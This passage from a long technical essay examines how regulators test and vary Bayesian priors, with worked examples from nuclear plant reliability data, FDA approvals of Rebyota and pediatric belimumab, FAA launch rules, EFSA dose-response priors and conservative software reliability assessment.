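| Failures in 200 tests | Chance of at least this many under the older model's prior | Weight on the older model's record, mixed with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Weight on the older model's record, mixed with Beta(0.5, 49.5) |
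|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99% | 88% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 96% | 73% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 87% | 49% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 66% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 13% | 4% |

Both mixtures eventually discard the old record, but the one with the reference prior needs four failures before its weight on that record falls below half. A sponsor therefore has to justify the vague prior as carefully as the mixture weight. For this device, a robust mixture with 20% on a non-informative component provides little protection against a moderate conflict, although it sounds cautious.

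Neither mixture helps much when the record is clean. With the reference prior, the weight on the old record rises to 99% and the probability of the claim is 76%, the same as with no discounting.

### How nuclear plants update industry averages

The prior and the data routinely conflict in nuclear risk assessment, because the prior is an industry average and a plant can easily be better or worse than average.

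The main US source of averages is *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), a report from Idaho National Laboratory. It gives a beta or gamma distribution for each type of failure, mostly from data for 2006 to 2020. The laboratory explains in *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* that it moved to the latest 15 years after comments from industry, so that the results would reflect recent performance. NRC uses the figures in its own risk models, partly to check the analyses that operators submit when they want to amend their licences.

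The handbook by Atwood and colleagues includes a test of whether the data are consistent with the prior. The analyst calculates the predictive probability of a result at least as extreme as the plant's, just as for the device. If the probability is very small, the analyst should question the prior before using it.

An example from NRC's training course shows the test on a plant where the prior and the data agree. *Bayesian Inference in Risk Assessment* (Smith and Koonce, 2015) describes a plant with two standby diesel generators, at least one of which must start and run for six hours if the plant loses outside power. The industry prior for a failure to start is Beta(0.957, 190), which has a mean of 0.5%. The plant's record in NRC's slides is one failure in 75 attempts, which raises the mean to 0.74%. Under the prior, the probability of one or more failures in 75 attempts was 27%, so the record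 does not conflict with the prior. The probability was 7.5% for two or more failures and 2.1% for three or more.

### When the average overwhelms the plant

Now suppose the plant had three failures in 75 attempts, a rate of 4%. The course's prior would give a posterior average of 1.5%, well below the plant's own rate but three times the industry's. Using the newer industry average would give a much lower figure. Ma and colleagues counted 136 failures to start in 61,363 demands on 234 generators, and summarise them as Beta(23.8, 10,700), with an average of 0.22%. Three failures in 75 attempts would raise that average only to 0.25%.

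| Industry prior | Average before the plant's record | Chance of three or more failures in 75 attempts | Average after three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course example, Beta(0.957, 190) | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 2020 average, Beta(23.8, 10,700) | 0.22% | under 0.1% | 0.25% |

The conflict is much more severe with the 2020 average, but the posterior shows less sign of it, because 75 attempts barely change a prior equivalent to more than 10,000. The accident model also magnifies the error. One way to lose all power is for both generators to fail to start. If the failures are independent, as in the course example, the model multiplies the two probabilities, so a sixfold difference for one generator becomes a 36-fold difference for the pair.

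The weight of these averages also varies a lot between types of failure. Ma and colleagues report the same 165,942 demands on the same 1,755 air-operated valves for failures to open and failures to close. For failures to close, they estimated the variation between plants and got Beta(0.638, 3,380). For failures to open, they pooled data from the whole industry and got Beta(50.5, 166,000). If a plant's valves failed to close three times in 500 demands, the estimate would rise fivefold, from 0.019% to 0.094%. If they failed to open three times in 500 demands, it would rise only from 0.030% to 0.032%. An operator that took both priors from the same table could easily miss this difference.

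Earlier editions suited this use better in one respect. Where data were thin, the laboratory deliberately used wide distributions so that a plant's own record could shift them. Ma and colleagues explain that the laboratory dropped the practice because wide distributions created too much uncertainty in the final core damage frequency, the expected rate of accidents that damage the reactor's fuel. The averages are meant mainly for NRC's own models, and narrower distributions suit that purpose.

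The laboratory recognises the problem. O'Reilly's *Generic Failure Data*, a textbook appendix, reports that Ma and colleagues caution anyone using the averages as priors for plant-specific updates to check that the prior is consistent with the plant's data. For the generators above, this check would have stopped the analyst from accepting 0.25% without further investigation.

### What the industry standard requires

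The ASME/ANS standard covers the same problem more broadly in its check that the posterior is reasonable (item DA-D4 in the 2009 edition). Its suggested tests include examining any inconsistency between the prior and the plant's data and finding the cause of an oddly shaped posterior.

The item contains no number, so an analyst could argue that 0.25% is reasonable because the prior carries so much more weight than 75 attempts. The better response is to ask whether a prior that treats plants as so similar suits a plant with this record, but that question is left mainly to the peer reviewers.

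Peer reviewers may also need to look at the software, because programs update lognormal priors in different ways. In a lognormal prior, the logarithm of the failure rate follows a normal distribution. Such priors are common in nuclear work, but no simple formula exists for the posterior. Some programs cut the prior into about a hundred slices and update each one, while others replace it with a beta or gamma distribution that has the same average and variance, then update that. *Discrepancy in the Results Generated from Bayesian Update of Lognormal Distributions* (Lin and Johnson, 2016) compares these two methods.

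Slicing the lognormal prior and replacing it with a gamma distribution can give very different answers. In one case, a gas turbine had run for 493 hours without a failure, and its prior had an average of 0.0085 failures per hour. Slicing gave a posterior average of 0.00125, and the gamma replacement gave 0.00026, just over a fifth of that. A direct calculation of the lognormal posterior supports the higher figure. The gamma distribution has the same average and variance as the lognormal but puts much more of its probability near zero, so a record without failures lowers its average further.

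Lin and Johnson found the largest gaps where the plant's data lay in or beyond the tail of the prior, and they recommend that software warn users when data and prior are not compatible. However, a warning based on the predictive check would have missed the gas turbine, because 493 hours without a failure had a probability of about 32% under the lognormal prior. It is safer for applicants to disclose the distribution their software actually updated, since an operator may report a lognormal prior but calculate with a gamma one.

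### A discount that failed review

Operators have also tried to solve the problem by weakening the industry priors. The Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group, which represents operators of the most common type of US reactor, drafted a report that used "weakly informed" priors to estimate failure rates across the industry. Idaho National Laboratory reviewed the draft for the NRC and judged the resulting distributions deficient for use in risk assessments at that time.

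One reason was that the group had not verified the factors it used to weaken the information from installed components. The laboratory also found a mistake in converting averages and variances into beta distributions, and the group's more basic error of using the posterior to modify the prior.

Revising the prior after seeing the results makes the data count twice. Suppose a device manufacturer saw two failures in 200 tests, decided its prior was too optimistic, moved the prior's average towards 1%, and reran the update. The new prior would fit the data well, but only because the manufacturer had built it from them. Any check for conflict between the two would show none, and the posterior would look more certain than 200 tests can justify. A manufacturer that loses confidence in its prior can say so and present a second analysis, provided it states that it chose the revised prior after seeing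 the results.

### Does a conflict show which side is wrong?

A sceptic could object that a warning of conflict is of little use to a regulator because it doesn't identify the cause. The predictive probability depends on the prior, the data and the statistical model that connects them, and a low value means only that the three fit badly together. If the device fails twice in 200 tests, the older version's record may be a poor guide to the new one. But a faulty test rig may have caused one of the failures, or both failed units may have come from one bad batch, in which case the tests were not independent. The manufacturer may also have been unlucky, since two or more failures would occur 3.4% of the time even if the prior were correct. In a risk assessment with 300 failure rates, a 5% threshold could produce up to 15 warnings on average even if every prior were correct.

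The possible explanations for a conflict between the prior and the data leave different traces, and a regulator can ask the applicant to look for them. Test logs may show a fault in the rig, and serial numbers would reveal a bad batch. Nuclear analysts already check their data in this way. Ma and colleagues describe how laboratory staff review industry failure reports and correct or remove suspect counts of demands and running hours before using them. For relief valves, which open to release excess pressure, the staff now count only real demands and leave out tests, because real demands better represent how the valves perform in place. If a plant's record conflicted with the industry average, a reviewer could first ask whether the plant had counted its tests.

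Chance is harder to rule out, but a formal check shows how plausible it is. For the linagliptin model that FDA's reviewers doubted, such a check would have shown no conflict. Even if the model's prediction had been exactly right, more than a third of trials of that size would have produced results at least as far from it as the actual result.

The regulator often does not need to know whether the prior or the data is wrong. After two failures, the probability that the device's claim is true is 8% under the manufacturer's prior and less than 1% under the reference prior. The claim fails under both priors, and the manufacturer has to find out why the prior and the data disagree if it wants to try again.

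How to handle a conflict matters more when the data look better than the prior. An operator whose pumps have failed much less often than the industry's would like to drop the industry average and rely on its own record. This may be justified, because its maintenance may be better. But if applicants can choose how to handle a conflict after seeing the data, they will tend to drop pessimistic priors and keep optimistic ones. A regulator can prevent this by requiring applicants to commit in advance to one response, such as discounting the prior by a fixed amount or switching to the reference prior, and to apply it whether the new data are better or worse than the prior predicted.

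## Showing what happens under other priors

A prior can pass every check for conflict with the data and still determine the result, as the manufacturer's did after 200 clean tests. The last of the four items, sensitivity, addresses this by having the applicant repeat the analysis under other priors and report whether the conclusion changes.

### Three ways to vary the prior

The simplest way to show the prior's influence is to replace the informative prior with a reference prior. In the device example, this lowers the probability of the claim from 76% to 47%. The comparison shows that the older model's record matters, but not how much of that record is needed to support the claim.

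A second way is to try a range of reasonable alternative priors. Suppose the regulator requires a probability of 70%. The applicant might check whether the result still meets that requirement when the older model's tests count for three-quarters, half or a quarter of their weight, or if the record had been slightly worse.

| Prior for the device | Probability of the claim after 200 clean tests | Passes at 70%? |
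|---|---|---|
| Older model's record, full weight | 76% | Yes |
| Three-quarters weight | 72% | Yes |
| Half weight | 66% | No |
| Quarter weight | 58% | No |
| No weight (reference prior) | 47% | No |
| Full weight, but with one more failure in the record | 29% | No |

The third way is a tipping-point analysis, in which the analyst works backwards from the pass mark to find the prior that only just meets it. For the device, this takes three steps.

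1. A standard normal variable falls within 1.036 of zero 70% of the time. By the shortcut used earlier, the second parameter of the posterior must then be about 537.
2. The reference prior and the 200 real tests supply 200.5 of that, which leaves about 337.
3. The older model's record contains 499 clean tests, so it must count at a weight of about 0.68.

A reviewer can now ask an engineer whether two-thirds of the old record carries over to the new valve, which is much easier to answer than whether Beta(0.5, 499.5) is a good prior.

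### What FDA and EMA ask for

In its 2026 draft, FDA wants sponsors to plan sensitivity analyses that use "a range of alternative reasonable choices" for the prior, and suggests varying the strength of borrowing. It considers these analyses most important when the prior is informative and has a large effective sample size. If the main analysis borrowed outside data, the study report should show posterior results at different degrees of borrowing. The sponsor should also comment on sensitivity in its overall conclusions.

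FDA's advice on sensitivity analyses does not mention tipping points, but readers can estimate the tipping point if the sponsor reports results for enough degrees of borrowing.

EMA's concept paper only lists topics for its future advice. For informative priors, the topics include "credibility analyses", such as tipping-point analysis, in which analysts find the priors that would lead to success and judge whether anyone could plausibly hold them. For non-informative priors, they include showing results under several priors, which in the device example would reveal how much the choice of vague prior matters. EMA also lists the repeated use of the same prior information, a topic that FDA's draft leaves out.

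### Rebyota with and without its phase 2 data

Rebyota's sponsor, Rebiotix, originally planned two phase 3 trials of about 300 patients each. But in 2013 FDA had said it would not enforce the usual paperwork for unapproved faecal transplants in patients whom standard treatment had failed. Rebiotix blamed this policy for its trouble recruiting, presumably because patients could get a transplant without risking a placebo. The company and FDA agreed to redesign the first trial so that it borrowed data from phase 2, and Rebiotix dropped the second.

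FDA (2022) set out the results in a briefing document for its outside advisers. Success meant that diarrhoea from the infection did not return within eight weeks.

| Source | Success with Rebyota | Success with placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 data borrowed | 25 of 39 (64%) | 19 of 43 (44%) | 20 points |
| Phase 3 | 126 of 177 (71%) | 53 of 85 (62%) | 9 points |
| Model combining the two | 71% | 57% | 13 points |

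The model gave a 99.1% probability that Rebyota was better than placebo. This exceeded the 97.50% threshold that FDA and Rebiotix had set as the equivalent of one successful trial, but not the 99.93% threshold they had set as the equivalent of two.

FDA's reviewers agreed that the trials were "generally exchangeable". Both were randomised, blinded and placebo-controlled, and they tested the same product in similar patients with similar definitions of success. Because the trials were not identical, FDA accepted a hierarchical model, which borrows less when results differ. During the review, FDA also asked Rebiotix to use the phase 3 rules to decide which phase 2 patients to count. The original and realigned analyses, each run on three patient populations, gave six probabilities between 98.6% and 99.7%, all between the two thresholds.

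Those six results show that the conclusion did not depend on how Rebiotix counted patients, but all six came from models that borrowed, so they cannot show whether it depended on borrowing. The published counts are enough for a rough check of that. The next table starts from flat priors and gives each phase 2 patient a fixed weight relative to a phase 3 patient, which is simpler than Rebiotix's model.

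| Weight of each phase 2 patient | Probability that Rebyota beats placebo |
|---|---|
| 0 (phase 3 alone) | 92% |
| 0.4 | 97.4% |
| 0.8 | 99.1% |
| 1 (full pooling) | 99.5% |

The phase 3 data alone meet neither threshold, and even full pooling with the earlier trial meets only the lower one. The tipping point for the lower threshold is a weight of about 0.4. That seems a modest weight to give an earlier trial of the same product, and it supports FDA's decision.

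The case is closer than this suggests, though, because the extra benefit came from a lower estimate for placebo. Borrowing reduced that estimate from 62% to 57% and left the estimate for Rebyota at 71%. Most phase 2 patients qualified by having had at least two recurrences, whereas one was enough in phase 3, so the phase 2 placebo group may have been more prone to relapse. If the analyst borrows only the difference between Rebyota and placebo, as FDA now prefers, full weight gives 98.4% and the tipping point rises to about 0.7. A single tipping point can therefore mislead a reader who doesn't know what the analyst was varying.

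In the *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action*, Wang (2022) recorded on 30 November 2022 that the review committee recommended approval. The indication covers adults who have taken antibiotics for a recurrent infection.

### Belimumab and the 55% weight

Belimumab treats lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. The FDA approved it for adults in 2011. The company then ran a trial in children aged 5 to 17. Because lupus is so rare in children, the company set a target of only 100 patients based on what was practical, and it enrolled 93 even after loosening the entry criteria. It did not plan a formal test of whether the drug worked.

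FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a case study for companies that develop drugs for rare diseases, compares the belimumab results with those of two adult trials. Patients counted as responders if their disease improved by a set amount after a year without worsening in other respects. An odds ratio above 1 favours belimumab.

| Trial | Responders on belimumab | Responders on placebo | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
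|---|---|---|---|
| First adult trial | 43% of 273 | 34% of 275 | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Second adult trial | 58% of 290 | 44% of 287 | 1.8 (1.3 to 2.6) |
| Children | 53% of 53 | 44% of 40 | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.5) |

The children's estimate looks much like the adults', but its interval is wide enough to include serious harm. On the children's data alone, the probability that belimumab helps is roughly 80%.

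FDA asked the company for a further analysis with a mixture prior. One component was based on the combined adult results at the dose the children received. The other was centred on no effect and carried only as much information as a very small number of patients. The analysts tried every weight from 0 to 1 for the adult component. The probability of a benefit in children was at least 97.5% when that weight was 0.55 or more.

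FDA interprets that weight as a 55% probability that the drug works similarly in children and adults. Its clinical reviewers thought it reasonable to assume at least that much because the course of the disease is similar in both groups, children had similar drug levels in their blood, and the trials had used the same main endpoint. Other results in the children supported this, as those on belimumab had a lower risk of severe flares and their flares came later. FDA also took into account that children with lupus had no approved treatment. It announced the approval on 26 April 2019, according to PharmTech (2019).

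This was a good use of a tipping point, because it gave clinicians a question they were qualified to answer. But a weight of 0.55 on the adult component is a stronger assumption than it looks. That component alone makes a benefit almost certain, and the other component gives it a probability of 50%. The mixture therefore gives a probability of about 78% that the drug works in children before the first child enrols.

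The tipping point also depends on the prior's other component. In a rough calculation from the published odds ratios, it is slightly above 0.5, close to FDA's figure, if that component is worth one patient per group, and about 0.7 if it is worth five. As with the device's mixture prior, making the other component vaguer leaves more weight on the old data. When that component is worth one patient per group, the children's results raise a starting weight of 0.55 on the old data to nearly 0.9.

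The timing was a weakness too. FDA requested the analysis after the trial, so the reviewers were judging whether 0.55 was reasonable when they already knew the drug needed that figure. They might or might not have accepted 0.7. Writing down an acceptable figure beforehand would have removed that doubt, and FDA now tells companies to plan such analyses before they see the data.

### When the same evidence counts twice

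Borrowed results can be counted more than once when someone later combines analyses that share them. Suppose two laboratories each test the manufacturer's device 200 times without a failure, and each starts from the older model's record. Each reports a 76% probability that the claim is true. A reader who combines the reports as if they were independent will count the 400 new tests once and the older model's 499 clean tests twice. The combined probability is then 91%, compared with 82% when the older record is counted only once.

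The same mistake is possible with Rebyota. FDA's briefing document accurately describes the phase 2 trial both as one of two studies intended to support efficacy and as the source of the data borrowed for the phase 3 analysis. A reader who treated the 99.1% and the phase 2 trial as separate pieces of evidence would count 82 patients twice.

Reusing the same evidence can cause problems even if nobody combines the results. A manufacturer might justify its valve, its pump and its backup pump with records from the same old plant. If that plant kept poor records, all three claims become weaker, even though the valve and pumps looked like separate safeguards.

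At an EMA meeting, a questioner asked how assessors should weigh benefits and risks when trials are no longer independent. According to EMA's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025), the reply was that borrowing is only one use of Bayesian methods. That is true, but it doesn't help an assessor whose applicant has borrowed. A better answer would be that applicants should state where else they have used the same evidence, and report the result without borrowing so that later analysts can safely combine it with other results.

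### If every reasonable prior gives the same answer

Applicants run sensitivity analyses in the hope of calling a conclusion robust. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Competent people can choose different priors for the same problem.
2. If the conclusion holds under all their priors, they don't need to agree on one.
3. The applicant has tried the full range of reasonable priors.
4. The regulator can therefore accept the conclusion without deciding which prior is right.

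The first premise needs little defence, and the second has mathematical support. If each of several priors gives the claim a posterior probability of at least 70%, so does any mixture of them, because the posterior probability under a mixture is a weighted average of those under the individual priors. A reviewer who is undecided between two such priors, and so mixes them, will therefore also reach a posterior probability of at least 70%.

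Agreement between results under different priors still does not rule out an error they all share. If the test rig misses one failure in three, every row of the device table is too optimistic. The priors may also all rest on the same evidence. Five of the table's six rows treat the older model's record as accurate or ignore it altogether.

The third premise causes most of the difficulty because somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable, a word FDA doesn't define. In practice, the sponsor proposes a range and FDA comments on it. For belimumab, FDA's clinicians made the final judgement. ISPE, a society for researchers who study drug safety in large populations, suggested in its comments on the draft that sponsors consider standardised frameworks for these analyses. A framework would make it harder for each sponsor to invent its own range, although a standard range that suits a cancer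 trial might be useless for a relief valve.

An applicant also has an incentive to report only a narrow range of priors. The manufacturer could report that the device passes with weights of 0.75, 0.9 and 1 for the older model's record, and describe the result as robust. Nothing in that report would be false, but a reviewer who asked for a weight of 0.5 would see the device fail.

Varying only the weight also tests too narrow a range of priors. Between no weight and full weight, the probability of the claim ranges from 47% to 76%, but one more failure in the old record lowers it to 29%. A sensitivity analysis that never changes the number of imaginary failures therefore omits the assumption most likely to reverse the conclusion.

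A range of priors can also be too wide. For any finite set of results, a sufficiently sceptical prior will make the claim fail. If the claim must hold under every reasonable prior, and the reference prior always counts as reasonable, the applicant gets no credit for relevant evidence and borrowing becomes pointless. Rebyota and belimumab in children would both have failed that test.

FDA suggests that a sceptical prior, one that doubts large benefits, may be appropriate where several closely related drugs have already failed. A regulator could apply the same principle to safety and ask for a pessimistic prior wherever similar products have a poor record. The range of priors would then be based on evidence, and a sponsor that wanted a narrower range would have to dispute that evidence.

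A tipping-point analysis avoids some of this argument because the applicant doesn't have to list the reasonable priors in advance. The applicant reports where the conclusion changes, and the regulator, rather than the applicant, judges whether a reasonable person could hold a prior beyond that point. This usually makes a tipping point more useful to a reviewer than a table of alternative priors chosen by the applicant, provided that the applicant varies the number of failures as well as the weight.

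### What a regulator can do when the answers differ

If reasonable priors lead to different conclusions, the new data are not enough to settle whether the claim is true, and the decision depends on a judgement about the old evidence. Regulators can judge that evidence differently. Participants at EMA's workshop discussed a Bayesian result that FDA had accepted and EMA had not, and attributed the difference to how far each agency trusted the prior information.

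The most direct response is to ask for more data, and the tipping point gives the amount. The device needs about 337 clean tests from the older model's record to bring the claim to 70%, so another 337 clean tests of the new device would do the same under the reference prior, without the old record. If tests are cheap, a regulator has little reason to accept anything less. More data is harder to ask for in a children's lupus trial whose sponsor had already struggled to find 93 patients.

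The regulator can also approve with conditions. It might limit the device to systems with a backup and require the operator to report every demand and every failure, so that use in the field supplies the missing tests. The conditions should state beforehand what would reopen the approval. For the device, one failure in the next few demands would cut the probability that the claim is true to about 29%, even with the old record at full weight. FDA has long taken a similar approach. When it approved belimumab for adults, it required the trial in children as a follow-up study and did not extend the approval to children until it had the trial's results.

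Conditions work badly where the first failure would be catastrophic, or where nobody would notice a failure. They also depend on the regulator being willing to withdraw a product that people have come to rely on.

Otherwise the regulator can reject the product or only the analysis. One plan described at the workshop was to borrow survival data between parallel trials in multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. Regulators rejected it as a main analysis because patients might differ between the trials, treatments given after the disease progressed could distort survival, and borrowing raised the risk of a false positive. One participant thought the case was ideal for borrowing, but the regulators present were more cautious and pointed out that a wrong claim in a product's official information can influence how doctors treat patients.

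The choice between these responses depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be and whether anyone can get better data. FDA accepted a 55% weight for belimumab when children with lupus had no approved drug and a larger trial wasn't feasible. The same weight would be harder to defend for a valve that the manufacturer could test another 337 times.

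## Priors set by the regulator or chosen as the worst case

So far, the applicant has chosen the prior and disclosed its effect. A regulator could avoid some of the resulting arguments by choosing the prior for the applicant. It could also ask the applicant to defend only a few limited beliefs, then assume the worst case for everything those beliefs leave open.

### One prior for every reactor

The NRC fixed the prior for the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, one of the indicators it uses to decide which reactors need closer attention. The index estimates how much a safety system's record over the past three years has changed the plant's core damage frequency. The system is rated green if the increase is below one in a million per year, and white, yellow or red if it is larger.

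For each type of part, the index subtracts a baseline from the current failure probability and multiplies the difference by the part's importance to the plant's risk. The current failure probability is a posterior mean, and every plant starts from the same prior for a given type of part. NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results*, published in 2005 after a trial at 20 reactors, explains and tests this choice.

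The index uses a constrained noninformative prior, which statisticians build from a single number, the industry's mean failure probability μ. They look for the distribution that has this mean and otherwise adds as little information as possible. For pass/fail data the result is close to a beta distribution. When failures are rare, its first parameter, a, is about 0.5, and the second follows from the mean:

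b = a × (1 − μ) / μ

Diesel generators had a mean failure-to-start probability of 0.5%, which gives a Beta(0.492, 97.9) prior. The NRC applies the same prior to each new three-year window and doesn't carry the old posterior forward, because a plant's performance can change.

The word "noninformative" is misleading here. For air-operated valves, which fail on about 0.1% of demands, the table in the NRC's report lists Beta(0.498, 498). This is almost the same as the manufacturer's prior in the device example, Beta(0.5, 499.5), which gave the claim a probability of 68% before any testing. A regulator's prior can therefore influence the result as much as an applicant's.

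### False alarms and missed faults

NRC had compared this prior with two alternatives in earlier research: the plant's raw failure rate with no prior, and an industry prior, which describes how long-run averages vary between plants. The table shows why the choice matters for a generator with a baseline failure probability of 0.5%. Beta(5, 995) is an invented example of a narrow industry prior.

| Method | Estimate after no failures in 75 attempts | After one failure | After three failures |
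|---|---|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | 0% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Constrained noninformative prior | 0.28% | 0.86% | 2.0% |
| Narrow industry prior | 0.47% | 0.56% | 0.74% |

A generator that performs exactly at the baseline has a 31% chance of failing at least once in 75 attempts. A single failure gives a raw rate of 1.3%, more than twice the baseline, even though the generator's reliability hasn't changed. The narrow prior avoids this false alarm, but its estimate barely rises after three failures. The NRC likewise reports that raw rates caused too many false alarms, the industry prior missed too much degradation, and the constrained noninformative prior best balanced the two problems.

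It still produced errors in both directions. In 17% to 24% of the systems in the trial, one more failure than expected in some part could turn the rating white. One pump failure at Palo Verde 2 in Arizona raised the index to three times the white threshold, even though that system would normally have about 0.4 failures in three years. At San Onofre 2 in California, six seawater pump failures left the index slightly better than the baseline, partly because the system had been out of service less than usual.

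NRC staff therefore proposed two more rules. The first caps the risk counted in the index for the most important failure, so that one failure alone cannot turn a system white. The second turns a system white after a set number of failures, whatever their calculated risk. At San Onofre, one more failure would have reached that number.

The staff then simulated the trial plants with every part performing at its baseline, so that any white rating was a false alarm. With failures from shared causes included, 4.4% of system ratings were white without the two rules and 2.9% with them. The staff also considered a mixture prior with one component for normal performance and another for degraded performance. It looked promising, but experts would first have had to agree on what counts as degraded and how common it is.

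### When the regulator's average is wrong

The trial also exposed a mistake in the industry averages. They were meant to describe 1995 to 1997, but the data came from the 1970s to the early 1990s, when parts failed more often. At those rates, the trial plants would have had about 177 failures over three years, but they had 72. Revised averages, based on data for 1999 to 2001, predicted about 84.

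The old averages would have made plants look better than they were, because the index compares each plant with the average. Unlike an applicant's bad prior, which affects one submission, this mistake affected every plant at once. But it was easier to find, because all the plants used the same table and NRC could check that table against their combined record.

Even when the regulator fixes the prior, operators still control the data. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, four diesel generator failures in one quarter left the index just short of white. The rating would have been white if the operator had classed one of them as a failure during a long run instead of in the first hour. Leaving out a failure could lower an index by up to 3.3 in a million per year, more than three times the white threshold. The NRC found several data errors in the trial, including failures and demands that operators had counted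 more than once.

### New rockets and the records of similar ones

An average failure rate works for pumps because hundreds of similar pumps are in service. A new rocket has no flight record and may differ substantially from any other rocket. US launch rules therefore specify which evidence an operator must use to estimate the probability of failure, but they do not set the probability.

Under 14 CFR 450.131, an operator seeking a launch licence must estimate the probability that its vehicle fails. If the vehicle has flown fewer than twice, the estimate must account for all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". After two flights, it must account for the vehicle's own record in a statistically valid way. An earlier launch rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) had much the same wording.

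The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the rule. Its draft circular, *Probability of Failure Analysis*, explains how to comply, though operators may use other methods. Under the circular, operators should judge similarity by the vehicle's design, the developer's approach to reliability, and the maturity of the developer's organisation, including its safety culture. They can also give less weight to less similar flights.

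The FAA illustrates the problem using the first two flights of new vehicles from new operators. It sorts these flights into three groups by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new.

| Group | Failures | Successes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19 | 48 | 28% |
| High | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Medium | 4 | 23 | 15% |
| Low | 5 | 21 | 19% |

The FAA tests the groups by giving each a beta distribution, starting from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, and checking how much the distributions overlap. The high group is distinct, but the other two overlap so much that an operator has no good reason to treat them as separate groups.

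The choice of group can affect the estimated failure probability far more than the operator's own flights. Suppose a company flies its new rocket twice without a failure and counts every comparison flight at full weight. The rocket's estimate is 62% if it belongs in the high group and 17% if it belongs with the other two. An operator has a strong incentive to argue for the group that gives the lower estimate. The FAA limits this by requiring a logical reason for each grouping criterion and a numerical threshold for statistical significance. But an operator that tried twenty plausible criteria would probably find one that passed by chance, so it should also disclose the criteria it rejected.

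An operator could also try to discard a bad flight record by calling its rocket a new vehicle. The FAA accepts that a major redesign, such as a different type of propulsion, can make earlier flights less relevant or irrelevant. It generally does not accept that argument for minor changes or for repairs made after an accident.

The FAA goes further than the FDA by suggesting a numerical trigger for reviewing an estimate that conflicts with later flights. After a failure, the operator counts the flights since the previous failure. If that number is below 1 / (1.5 × the predicted failure probability), the operator should re-examine its method. With a prediction of 5%, the limit is about 13 flights. The trigger is very sensitive, because even if 5% were exactly right, about half of all failures would come within 13 flights of the previous one. That sensitivity is acceptable in a rule that only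 prompts a review, but the trigger would be a poor reason to reject an estimate.

### Ready-made priors for toxicology

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) is moving towards standard priors for chemicals in food. Toxicologists estimate a benchmark dose, the dose that causes a small, specified change in a test population, as a starting point for setting safe exposure. *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) recommended Bayesian methods to estimate it. *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) follows EFSA's guidelines and defines prior distributions as part of the method, so assessors don't need to devise their own.

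The rules for using a more informative prior are less developed. *Compilation of NTP and published dose‐response data*, a study for EFSA's online analysis platform, concludes that users need more guidance on such priors. It also creates a repository of them, using the US National Toxicology Program's database. An assessor can take a prior from this repository, where others can inspect it, but still has to show that the chemicals it was derived from resemble the one under review.

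Standard priors also require agreement on the model, because a shared prior for a parameter is useful only if the parameter means the same thing in every model. The minutes of a meeting between EFSA and RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, record RIVM's objection that EFSA averages models with incompatible assumptions about how responses vary (EFSA, 2024).

### Assuming the worst about everything else

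The FAA's draft gives an example of choosing the worst case that the evidence allows. Suppose the evidence suggests that between 40% and 60% of a two-stage rocket's failures will occur in the first stage. A cautious analyst would use 60% for launches from Vandenberg in California, where first-stage failures expose more people to debris, and 40% for launches from Cape Canaveral in Florida, where second-stage failures do.

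Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini and colleagues developed this idea into conservative Bayesian inference, for critical software such as the systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Evidence about such software, such as how carefully its developers worked, may support a statement like "we are 90% sure that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands", but it rarely supports a full prior distribution. As *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains, the method considers every prior that fits that statement and reports the result least favourable to the claim. This is a sensitivity analysis over all those priors.

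A basic theorem shows how this works. Let p be the probability of failure on one demand. The assessor is willing to defend only one belief, that p is at most ε with probability θ. The claim is that p is below b, a less demanding limit than ε. After n tests without a failure, the lowest probability that any prior consistent with this belief can give the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

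The proof is short.

1. A software system with failure probability p passes n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises.
2. The assessor must put probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε. The tests support this part least if it all sits at ε, the worst value allowed.
3. The remaining 1 − θ does the most damage if it makes the claim false while still passing the tests as often as possible. It therefore all sits at b, the best value that fails the claim.
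4. Bayes' theorem applied to these two points gives the formula.

The device claim discussed earlier is that p is below 0.001. If the manufacturer can defend a 90% prior probability that p is at most 0.0001, then 200 clean tests give the claim a probability of at least 91.5%. Raising that minimum to 95% would take about 830 clean tests.

### How much the applicant has to say

The result depends heavily on which beliefs the applicant defends. The beliefs in the next table come from the manufacturer's original prior, Beta(0.5, 499.5), and each row specifies more of that prior than the one before.

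| Beliefs the manufacturer defends | Lowest probability of the claim after 200 clean tests |
|---|---|
| 25% that p is at most 0.0001 | 28% |
| 68% that p is below 0.001 | 68% |
| Both of these | 70% |
| The probability of p being below each of five values from 0.0001 to 0.005 | 73% |
| The whole prior | 76% |

The probability in the second row does not rise with testing. If the manufacturer says only that the claim is 68% likely, the least favourable prior puts 68% of the probability just below 0.001 and the rest exactly at 0.001. No realistic number of tests can distinguish between these two values, so the probability stays at 68% after 200 clean tests or 20,000. For testing to raise it, the manufacturer must defend a prior belief in a stricter bound than the one claimed.

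Further down the table, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes the same convergence for the probability that software will handle a further series of demands without failing.

Nobody has to believe a worst-case prior, because it is used to calculate a lower limit. An engineer has no reason to think that a device's failure rate must be either exactly 1 in 10,000 or exactly 1 in 1,000, but a prior that assumes this can still give the limit. A regulator that accepts the stated belief and the model of the tests therefore need not argue about the rest of the prior.

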